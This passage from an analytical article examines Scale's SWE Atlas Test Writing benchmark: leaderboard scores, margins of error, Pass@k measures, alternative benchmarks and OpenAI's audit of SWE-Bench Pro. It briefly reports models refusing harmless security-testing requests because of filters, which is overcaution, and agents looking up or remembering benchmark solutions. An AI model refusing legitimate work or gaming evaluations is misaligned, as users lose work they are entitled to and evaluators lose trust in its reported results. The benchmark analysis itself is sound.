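Cutting off the network would not remove solutions from packages already installed in the container, one of the places agents looked. Task authors would have to find and delete those copies without breaking the software. Cutting off the network also would not stop a model from using solutions it memorized during training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their own setup has this limitation, although it prevents lookups during a trial.

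New tasks that stay private protect against both problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and checks them for similarity against 93 public datasets. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for unfair rubric items, as they can with Scale's. Scale could keep its 90 public tasks and add a smaller private set written to the same standard. A much higher score on the public tasks than on the private ones would be a sign that an agent had remembered or found some of the answers.

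## The scores since April 2026 and how to read them

When the leaderboard opened, GPT-5.4 in Codex led with 44.4%. By November, seven agents had passed it. These are the top ten of the 24 agents that Scale Labs lists:

| Place | Agent | Scaffold | Resolve rate | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% | ±5.3 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% | ±5.6 |
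| 3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6% | ±5.8 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% | ±5.9 |
| 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% | ±5.9 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 49.6% | ±5.9 |
| 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 45.9% | ±6.0 |
| 8 | GPT-5.4 (leader at launch) | Codex | 44.4% | ±6.0 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | Codex | 42.6% | ±6.0 |
| 10 | GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 41.5% | ±6.0 |

Several of the newest models are missing, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the best agent available today may score higher than 67%. Scale has access to at least two of them, since Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page has results for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on other benchmarks.

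### Uneven progress

Anthropic's models improved much faster than OpenAI's. In Claude Code, the Opus models went from 36.7% (Opus 4.6) to 38.5%, 49.6% and then 62.2% (Opus 5). In Codex, OpenAI's models went from 39.0% (GPT-5.3 Codex) to 44.4%, 42.6%, 45.9% and then 50.7% (GPT-6 Astra). GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5.4, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Google's small models improved about as much as Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.7%, both in mini-SWE-agent, although the later model probably had the higher step limit.

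GLM 5.2 scored 41.5%, the highest of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. That is about what the best proprietary models scored in mini-SWE-agent at launch. But the gap between the best open-weight model and the best agent overall has grown since launch, from 16 points to 26. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 27.1%, below the older GLM 5's 28.7%.

### How large a gap has to be

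Fable 5.1's score fits 181 successes in 270 trials, and Opus 5's fits 168. Luck could account for a difference of 13 trials, because an agent doesn't do exactly the same thing each time it attempts a task. For a success rate p in n independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Fable 5.1, this gives 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 270) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points. If Scale repeated the run many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the agent's true rate about 95% of the time. Scale Labs uses a refined version called the Wilson interval, which for Fable 5.1 extends 5.3 points above the score and 5.8 below. The leaderboard's ±5.3 matches the upper side.

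A gap between two agents has a larger margin than either score, because luck affects both. The margins combine like the sides of a right triangle. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5:

√(5.6² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.1

The gap between them is 4.8 points, so the leaderboard doesn't establish which one is better at writing tests. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Gap | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
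| Fable 5.1 over Fable 5 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Opus 5 over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.5 | 1.8 | 8.4 |

GPT-6 Astra came several releases after GPT-5.4 and scored 6.4 points higher, but even that gap is within the margin of error. It is evidence that Astra is better, but only weak evidence.

On its Codebase QnA page, Scale Labs handles ties by defining an agent's rank as one plus the number of agents whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Under this rule, six agents shared first place on the Scale Labs leaderboard for Refactoring in June, with scores from 42.4% to 54.8%. On Test Writing, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would share first place under the same rule, but the current table numbers the agents from 1 to 24 without ties.

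Scale's rule is stricter than it needs to be. Two intervals of ±5.6 points overlap until the scores are 11.2 points apart, but the calculation above requires a gap of only about 8 points. Agents that share a rank may therefore differ by more than chance would explain.

### Why 270 trials can count for fewer

All these margins assume that the trials are independent, but the three trials of each task tend to have the same result because some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent always solves the k6 task and never solves the mail task from paperless-ngx, running each task three times produces six results but no more information than running each once.

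If an agent always got the same result when it repeated a task, 270 trials would contain only as much information as 90. Fable 5.1's margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 90) ≈ 0.097, or nearly 10 points. The published margin would be right if every task were equally hard. The size of this problem, which statisticians call clustering, depends on how often an agent's repeated attempts at a task give the same result.

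### Pass@1, Pass@3 and Pass³

Three measures describe what happens over repeated attempts. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks three times each:

| Task | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| D | Fail | Fail | Fail |

- **Pass@1** is the share of all trials that pass, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. This is the resolve rate on the leaderboard.
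- **Pass@3** is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, here 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- **Pass³** is the share of tasks that it solves every time, here 1 out of 4, or 25%.

Scale Labs published Pass³ for the agents it tested at launch, but only for SWE Atlas as a whole, and Test Writing makes up less than a third of those tasks. Six of the fourteen results show the range:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass³ | Drop |
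|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent | 31.8% | 21.1% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 15.2% | 6.0% | 61% |

Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code have almost the same average, but Opus had about 1.5 times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 is the better choice for a developer who plans to run an agent once and trust the result. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex raised its average by 5.5 points but barely changed the share of tasks it solved on every attempt, so nearly all of the gain came from tasks it solved only some of the time.

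Across the suite, Pass@3 was two to three times as high as Pass³. Siegel concludes that an agent that solves a task once in three attempts isn't reliable enough for real use, but that depends on whether a developer can tell which attempt succeeded. A developer can often check a bug fix by rerunning the program. Tests are harder to check, because all three attempts may pass on the working code and the developer has to notice which one leaves out an important case. Pass@3 is therefore a generous measure of how useful an agent is for test writing.

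The leaderboard doesn't show Pass³ for newer agents, and readers can't work it out from the average. Fable 5.1's 181 successes could come from 60 tasks that it solved three times and one that it solved once, which would give a Pass³ of 67%. They could also come from 89 tasks that it solved twice and one that it solved three times, which would give a Pass³ of 1%. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the plausible range between them matters to anyone who wants to use the agent unsupervised.

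### A better estimate of the margin

The consistency figures also show that trials of the same task are far from independent. If GPT-5.4 in Codex had an independent 43.5% chance of passing each trial, it would have passed all three on about 8% of the tasks (0.435³). It passed all three on 29%.

When each task has three trials, clustering multiplies the margin of error by:

√(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same task, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for trials that always agree. GPT-5.4's Pass@1 and Pass³ put ρ between 0.42 if the model solved no tasks exactly twice and 0.71 if it solved none exactly once. The margin should then be 1.36 to 1.56 times as wide.

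If Fable 5.1 is about as consistent on Test Writing as GPT-5.4 was on the suite, its margin is around 8 points instead of the published 5.3. This estimate is rough because a stronger agent may behave differently on one part of the suite.

The wider margin applies when predicting how an agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. On a rerun of the same 90 tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same, so the margin is roughly 3 to 4 points, smaller than the published one. The margin for the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would then be about 4 to 6 points, so even their order could change on a rerun.

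The fairest way to compare two agents would be task by task, because both attempted the same 90 tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower both scores, so its effect would partly cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. If Scale published each agent's result on every task, readers could make this comparison, and some gaps that now look inconclusive might turn out to be real.

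### Acceptance tests and programming languages

Scale Labs broke down the launch results by type of test for four agents in native scaffolds. All four did relatively well on unit and integration tests and poorly on acceptance tests, which is plausible because acceptance tests need a lot of setup.

The benchmark has only five acceptance tasks. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of all possible acceptance tasks, about the same as its overall score, and always gets the same result when it repeats a task. It would still have about a one-in-three chance of solving at most one of the five, just because of which tasks the benchmark happened to include. Testing four agents doesn't make the evidence four times as strong, because they all attempted the same five tasks. One unfair rubric item could make all four fail the same task.

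The results by programming language have a different problem, which is that they combine all three parts of SWE Atlas:

| Language | Tasks in the suite | Of these, Test Writing | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 84 | 44 | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 56 | 8 | 50.9% | 49.9% |
| Go | 106 | 38 | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| C and C++ | 38 | 0 | 17.5% | 24.1% |

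The low scores for C and C++ come entirely from questions about code and from refactoring, not from writing tests. Python is the only language in which more than half of the tasks come from Test Writing. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in Python than in Go, but Opus 4.7 scored only 2 points higher, so there is little reason to think Go tests are harder for agents in general.

### Runs that security filters stopped

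Fable 5 produced no tests in some trials, which Scale Labs reports it scored as zero. According to Scale Labs, the model refused more often than usual because the requests set off security filters. The requests were harmless, but a filter designed to stop hackers could easily misclassify a request to test software like the password scanner TruffleHog as an attack.

Scale hasn't published the number of refusals, which could greatly affect how Fable 5's score should be read. Its 55.6% fits 150 successes in 270 trials. If filters stopped 27 trials, Fable 5 succeeded in 62% of the rest. If they stopped 46, it succeeded in 67%, the same as Fable 5.1's overall score.

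The other parts of SWE Atlas suggest that refusals explain much of the improvement from one model to the next:

| Part | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change | Refusals reported for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase QnA | 39.0% | 60.0% | +21.0 | Yes |
| Test Writing | 55.6% | 67.0% | +11.4 | Yes |
| Refactoring | 54.8% | 56.7% | +1.9 | No |

Fable 5.1 scored much higher than Fable 5 on the two parts where Scale reported refusals, but barely higher on the third. Fable 5's Codebase QnA score is also oddly low for its generation, since Opus 4.8 scored 57.3% there. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on Ruby on Rails programming tasks the day after its release and remarked that "it does security work now". So some of the 11-point gain on Test Writing probably came from looser or more accurate filters. If Fable 5 looked up any solutions online, that would have narrowed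 the gap.

Scale says it scores refusals as zero because that reflects what a user would experience. A developer whose request is refused has no tests, whatever the reason. Excluding refused trials would also raise the score of a model that declined tasks it was likely to fail.

One argument against the rule is that it makes the score depend on a company's safety settings as well as the model's skill, and those settings can change quickly while the model stays the same. The rule also penalizes an agent for refusals that many users would never see. A team that makes accounting software would seldom trigger a security filter, so Fable 5's score understates what the model could do for them. Scale could keep the rule and publish the number of refusals beside the score, which would help both kinds of reader.

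On the Test Writing leaderboard, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have an asterisk, but the footnote mentions only Fable 5. The matching footnote on Scale Labs' Codebase QnA page also mentions GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither page explains the asterisk on Fable 5.1, or the one that GPT-6 Astra has on Codebase QnA but not on Test Writing. The most likely explanation is that filters stopped some of those models' runs too, in which case Fable 5.1's score of 67% is slightly lower than it would have been without them.

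Scale may not have counted every unfinished trial as a failure. GPT-5.4's published score is 44.36%, which isn't possible with 270 trials (the closest possible scores are 44.07% and 44.44%) but fits 118 successes in 266. GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 38.98% fits 99 successes in 254 trials. The missing trials were probably technical failures that Scale left out. Counting them as zero would lower GPT-5.3 Codex's score by about 2 points.

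### Comparison with issue resolution and the rest of the suite

Issue resolution now looks almost solved compared with test writing. Scale Labs lists Opus 5 at 99.4% on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro and 98.0% on its hard version, but at 62.2% on Test Writing. In May, Siegel put the top scores in the high 50s on SWE-Bench Pro and the mid-40s on Test Writing. The gap between the two benchmarks was therefore less than 15 points for the top scores in May, and is now 37 points for Opus 5, one of the best agents.

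Part of that growth comes from the benchmarks. The second version of SWE-Bench Pro replaced a version that had many faulty tasks, so better models explain only part of the rise from the high 50s to 99%. Test Writing's strict grading may also keep even a perfect agent well below 99%.

Test Writing is still useful for comparing the leading agents. Fable 5.1 is 13 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is well outside the margin of error, whereas the top three agents on the full second version of SWE-Bench Pro are within 0.3 points of one another.

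Within SWE Atlas, Test Writing and Codebase QnA have improved about twice as much as Refactoring:

| Part | Best score in spring | Best score in November | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase QnA | 40.8% (GPT-5.4) | 63.2% (Opus 5) | 22.4 |
| Test Writing | 44.4% (GPT-5.4) | 67.0% (Fable 5.1) | 22.7 |
| Refactoring | 48.6% (Opus 4.7) | 59.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 10.5 |

A good score on one part of SWE Atlas doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 16 points on Test Writing and by less than 1 on Codebase QnA, but trails it by 2 on Refactoring. The same Claude judge grades all three parts, so a general bias toward Claude models can't easily explain this pattern. GLM 5.2 also does better on Codebase QnA, where it comes fifth with 48.1%, than on Test Writing. For choosing an agent to write tests, the Test Writing score is therefore a better guide than an average for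 the suite.

### Scores that model makers publish

Some companies run the benchmark themselves. The Chinese company MiniMax included Test Writing in its chart of results for M3, an open-weight model released in June. M3 scored 30.8%, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which lists the chart's figures. M3 is not on Scale's leaderboard, where that score would put it just below Meta's first Muse Spark model.

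MiniMax describes its method in the notes to its announcement, and it differs from Scale's in several ways:

| | MiniMax | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold for MiniMax models | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
| Processors | 4 | 16 |
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Runs per task | 4 | 3 |

The extra run makes the score slightly more precise, while the smaller container and shorter time limit could have made M3 fail some tasks with slow test suites. MiniMax writes that its evaluation follows Scale's official logic but doesn't name the judge it used. For its chart, MiniMax ran its own models and Opus 4.7 itself but copied the scores of GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Scale, so the comparison with Opus 4.7 is the fairest in the chart.

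MiniMax also reports that M3 beat GPT-5.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. On Test Writing, however, M3 scored about 12 points lower. That gap is too large for the simple margin of error to explain, although the different setups may account for some of it. This is further evidence that a model that is better at fixing issues isn't necessarily better at writing tests.

Websites that collect scores can make such results look more impressive than they are. In June, LLM Stats named M3 the leader on Test Writing because it was the only model listed for the benchmark. At the time, GPT-5.4's score was almost 14 points higher on Scale's leaderboard.

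A published score may also come from a version of the model that customers can't use. Meta reported 59.4% on Codebase QnA for Muse Spark 1.3, which would place it third on Scale's leaderboard for that part. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* notes that the score came from the model's "max" setting, which developers couldn't yet build on.

To keep its leaderboards fair, Scale Labs features a model only the first time the organization behind it encounters the prompts. This rule is hard to enforce for Test Writing because anyone can download the tasks and run them as often as they like before asking Scale for an official score.

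## What a score says about test writing in practice

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 67% of the time at adding tests to code that already worked. Developers also write tests to find bugs and to check code they have just written, and the score is much weaker evidence of how well the model would do at those tasks.

### Protecting code and finding bugs in it

The k6 request contains the sentence "The code is working correctly." The mutation check depends on the same assumption in every task, because all of the agent's tests must pass on the unmodified project.

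Suppose the online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more, but its code gives free shipping only above 50. An agent that has read the shop's documentation might write this test:

```python
def test_50_dollar_order_ships_free():
    order = Order(price=50, shipping=5)
    assert order.total() == 50
```

The code returns 55, so the test and the submission both fail, even though the agent has found a real bug. If the agent changes the expected total to 55, the test passes, but it now requires the wrong total. A developer who later corrects the shipping rule will see the test fail and may think the correction is wrong. The agent could instead leave out the 50-dollar order and tell the user about the problem, but the three checks give no credit for that.

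Nobody has published a count of how often this happens in Test Writing, but well-kept projects do contain such faults. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark in which many reference solutions started as changes that real projects had already accepted. When Cognition reviewed them, it frequently found subtle edge cases, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the project's own version. One of Cognition's auditing agents also found a security vulnerability in a project's code. Some of the differences may be unrelated to bugs, but agents in Test Writing have instructions to look for edge cases, where they are most likely to run into a fault.

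Scale's assumption that the existing code is correct is reasonable. The code supplies an expected result for every input, and without it an expert would have to decide the right behavior for each case an agent might test. Before refactoring, a team also needs tests that record current behavior. But a high score doesn't show that an agent would notice when the code is wrong.

Scale could use material it already has to measure whether agents' tests find bugs the agents weren't told about. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, each task in the original version came from two consecutive commits, with tests that failed on the earlier one and passed on the later one. A task author could pick a pair whose later commit fixes a bug, give the agent the earlier commit, and request tests for the affected feature without mentioning the bug. A test that failed on the earlier commit and passed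 on the later one would have found the bug.

### A single request and a single run

In ordinary work, a developer who notices a missing case can ask the agent to add it, but Test Writing tasks don't allow this. The resolve rate therefore probably underestimates how well agents would do for a team that reviews their tests, since many failed submissions may need only one more test. It is more accurate for teams that merge tests without reading them.

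Another Scale benchmark, HiL-Bench, tests whether agents recognize that information is missing and ask about it. Its top three models on Scale Labs' index of leaderboards are Muse Wonder 1.0 (80%), Muse Spark 1.3 (67%) and GPT-6 Astra (65%). Claude models hold the top three places on Test Writing, but none is in the top three on HiL-Bench. A developer who tends to give vague requests and answer questions later may want to look at both results.

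The grader also runs the agent's tests only once on the working code, so it can easily miss a flaky test, which sometimes fails even though the code is correct. A test that fails by accident once in 20 runs has a 95% chance of getting through. If the project runs its tests 40 times a day, that test will raise two false alarms a day on average, and developers will soon start ignoring it.

The k6 task shows how an agent could write such a test. The task requires the slow user's exact number of iterations, which depends on how quickly the other users finish theirs. On a busy computer, the other users may fall behind and the slow user may run an extra iteration. Running each submission ten times on the working code would expose many tests like this, but it would take more computing time.

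Scale Labs warns against treating a good score as proof that an agent is safe to use in production. It recommends keeping code review and human approval, especially where safety, security or legal compliance is at stake.

### Reproducing a reported bug

SWT-Bench grades a different skill. The agent receives a bug report from a real Python project and has to write a test that reproduces the bug. The required results are nearly the reverse of Test Writing's:

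| Benchmark | Result on the current code | Result on the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Test Writing | Pass | Fail, once stubs have replaced the functions |
| SWT-Bench | Fail, because the bug is there | Pass, once the bug is fixed |

The test for the 50-dollar order would fail Test Writing's mutation check, but it would be a good answer in SWT-Bench if a customer had reported the wrong charge.

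This makes SWT-Bench's design more relevant to a team that wants an agent to confirm bug reports. A test that reproduces the bug proves that the report is real and later shows whether the fix works. The test also has to contain the correct expected value, which the agent can't copy from the faulty code's output.

But an agent can do well on SWT-Bench by confirming bug reports, without thinking of any case they leave out. It could still be poor at working out which parts of an unfamiliar feature need tests.

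### Coverage and mutation scores

Benchmarks such as TestGenEval instead measure how much of the code the tests execute and what share of small artificial faults they detect. These measures don't require an expert to write a checklist, so a benchmark can include far more code. They also give partial credit, so tests that catch eight of ten faults score 80% instead of zero.

A mutation score would catch weak assertions, such as `order.total() > 0`, that Scale's stubs miss. SWE-Mutation showed that tests miss realistic mutants much more often than simple ones, so the score would still depend on the choice of faults.

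Neither measure solves the problem of the 50-dollar order, because the tests still have to agree with the existing code. Neither detects missing code, either. If the shop's code doesn't handle refunds, there are no refund lines to execute or damage, so the tests could still reach 100% on both measures. An expert's checklist could in principle include refunds, but a Test Writing checklist can't, because a test for a missing feature would fail on the current code.

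### What a maintainer would accept

FrontierCode comes closest to the way most people use coding agents, because the agent must make a change to a project and the quality of its tests is part of the grade. The first version, which Cognition released in June, has 150 tasks. The agent receives a short description and the project's general guidelines for testing and style. Some grading criteria are "blockers", and a submission that fails one scores zero because a maintainer would refuse the change. The other criteria determine how many points an acceptable submission gets.

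Claude Opus 4.8 led in June, with 51.8% on all tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The October version has 43% more blockers per task, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1. Cognition reports 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

In Test Writing, the tests are the whole assignment, so an agent that never writes them during other work could still get a high score. FrontierCode can show whether an agent writes useful tests without being specifically asked. Cognition counts "nontrivial tests that actually catch bugs" among what developers expect but often don't mention.

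FrontierCode's headline score is a weak measure of test writing because it combines test quality with correctness, style and other criteria. An agent that scores 45% might write excellent tests for badly designed code, or poor tests for well-designed code. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people evaluate such products.

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have results on both benchmarks, rank in that order on Test Writing, as they did on FrontierCode's hardest tasks in June. With three models, the order would match by chance one time in six, so this is only mild evidence that the two benchmarks measure related skills.

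### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Every Test Writing task gives the agent code that somebody else wrote and that probably works, which it often lacks in daily use. If the agent misunderstands a rule, its test will usually fail on that code, and the agent can find out why.

This safeguard disappears when the agent also wrote the code. Suppose a developer asks for free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more, and the agent takes this to mean orders above 50. It writes `price > 50` and then a test asserting that shipping is charged on a 50-dollar order. The test passes. The test would also fail on a stub that returns 0, so it would get through a mutation check. The passing test shows the developer only that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the request.

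Mocks can hide the same kind of mistake. A mock is a fake version of some part of the software, which returns whatever the test's author tells it to. Developers use mocks to avoid charging a real credit card or waiting for a slow server. Here, a mock replaces the service that works out the shop's sales tax:

```python
def test_total_includes_tax():
    tax_service = Mock()
    tax_service.tax_for.return_value = 2
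    order = Order(price=20, shipping=5, tax_service=tax_service)
    assert order.total() == 27
```

The agent treats the service's return value as an amount in dollars, but it is a rate, such as 0.10 for a 10% tax. If the agent also wrote `total`, it probably made the function add the returned value to the price and shipping. The test then passes, but the real shop charges $25.10 instead of $27.

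If the agent had been testing working code, it would have discovered its mistake. The correct function multiplies the price by the rate, so the mocked value of 2 would produce a tax of 40 dollars and a total of 65, and the test would fail. Test Writing therefore gives agents some protection against bad mocks, and they don't have that protection when they build a feature from scratch.

The protection has limits even there. If the mock is correct today but the tax service changes next month, the test will still pass. The mutation check can't detect this because its stubs break only the functions under test, not the services around them. A rubric item could require the test to use the real service, but only if the task's author thought to include it.

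Agents also tend to leave the same gaps in their tests as in their code. Cognition gives the example of a bug in two parallel pieces of code when the request mentions only one. An agent that overlooks the second piece will probably not test it either. Cognition also cites experiments by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, in which patches that passed SWE-bench's tests were often not good enough for the projects' maintainers. Those tests came from the projects, so an agent's own tests would be an even weaker reason to accept its patch.

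A developer can make the tests more independent of the code by having the agent write them first, from the request alone. The tests should fail before the feature exists and pass afterwards, as in SWT-Bench. The developer can then check a short list of expected results before any code depends on them, since the agent may still have misunderstood the request. A mistake is much easier to spot in "a 50-dollar order costs 55 dollars" than as a wrong sign in a long patch.

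Having a second agent write the tests should also help, though probably less than it seems. Pombal and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to overlook the same mistakes when they act as judges, and this could also be true when they write tests.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

All of this assumes that the tasks are fair. There is some reason to check, because in July OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro, another Scale benchmark, which OpenAI had recommended in February.

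OpenAI ran a language-model filter over the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its own project. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them distinguish details a careful programmer could work out from details nobody could guess. After agents had investigated a task several separate times, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision on whether it was broken. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

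In the other review, five software engineers judged each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the correct solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

One of the broken tasks required a function that writes out a table of contents. The instructions specified the format down to the spacing, and the examples had one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

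The estimate could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed. It also depends on judgment, as the gap between 200 and 249 shows. A separate audit of the whole set, described on the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because a broken task can still be solvable. For example, some of the tasks OpenAI considered broken had tests so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass.

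The scores confirm that models could pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark to reach that score. Lenient tests, memorized solutions or lucky guesses could explain this.

### Scale's repairs

Scale AI had been fixing individual tasks before the audit. A February 9 notice in its *SWE-Bench Pro* repository announces the removal of some unit tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. Those tests would have failed all solutions from January 1, 2026 on, even correct ones.

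The larger revision was the second version, which Dan and colleagues presented after the audit. They report 642 runs per model, apparently one per task. If those tasks all come from the old public set of 731, Scale dropped 89. OpenAI's reviewers considered 200 to 249 tasks broken, so in that case Scale must have repaired many of the others or disagreed that they were broken.

Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% suggests that the repairs left hardly any tasks that require a detail an agent has no way of knowing, unless the model remembered those details from training. The score can't show whether Scale fixed the lenient tests, because lenient tests raise scores. To check that, someone would have to write plausible but wrong solutions and see whether they fail the tests.

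### Which faults could carry over to Test Writing

For SWE-Bench Pro, Scale searched projects' histories for commits that came with suitable tests, which developers had written to check one particular solution. Experts then wrote instructions to match. In Test Writing, by contrast, one engineer prepares the request, the code-breaking patch and the rubric together.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which would look like this in Test Writing:

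| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Equivalent in Test Writing | How likely it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated way of writing the code | A must-have demands an unstated way of writing the test | Possible |
| Instructions leave out something the tests require | A must-have covers a case the request doesn't suggest | Likely in some tasks |
| Tests miss incomplete solutions | Stubs or must-haves let weak tests through | Certain in some tasks |
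| Instructions contradict the tests | The request contradicts the rubric or the working code | Less likely |

The k6 item that names `assert.Equal` is a possible case of the first type. OpenAI's distinction between reasonable ambiguity and missing information helps in judging it. The request is to follow existing test patterns when checking the slow user's count. If the neighboring tests all use `assert.Equal`, an agent could find that out, and the item is needlessly strict but fair. If they also use `require.Equal`, the item is unfair.

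The larger worry is cases that the request doesn't suggest, because Scale deliberately leaves out details and then requires every must-have. An engineer who has spent days with a project may think a case is obvious when a newcomer would not. Scale's reviewers may also have failed to catch some of these items, especially if they read the rubric before trying to answer the request themselves.

Contradictions should be rarer than in SWE-Bench Pro because the same person writes both sides and must supply reference tests that pass. If a request gave a wrong expected value, the agent would quickly find the error, since it can run its tests on the working code.

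The Test Writing scores imply that at most 29 of the 90 tasks are impossible. Fable 5.1's result is consistent with 181 successes, and each task can contribute at most three, so it must have solved at least 61 tasks at least once. The true number of impossible tasks is probably much lower, because other agents may have solved some of the remaining 29. But if even nine were impossible, the highest possible score would be 90%, and an agent at 67% would be closer to the maximum than it appears.

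### The missing independent audit

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of Test Writing. MiniMax came closest to an outside rerun, but it changed the setup, was promoting its own model and didn't report whether the tasks were fair.

Outside benchmark results have become a routine part of choosing a model, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the grading requires, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. It would also include a separate score for any tasks known to be cleaner than the rest.

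Test Writing meets part of this standard. Scale publishes the rubrics, the code-breaking patches, margins of error and a check for copied solutions. It hasn't published the reviewers' verdicts on individual items or a score for the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. OpenAI also falls short. Ganhotra points out that it announced its finding about SWE-Bench Pro without releasing the labels for each task, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted as broken or compare its list with the tasks Scale changed.

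An audit of Test Writing would be a much smaller job than OpenAI's. Five engineers reviewing all 90 tasks would produce 450 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the tasks OpenAI flagged. Each engineer could read only the request and the code, list the cases they would test, and then open the rubric. A must-have that none of the five had listed would be a good candidate for removal, and Scale could use its judge's existing verdicts to recalculate every agent's score without it.
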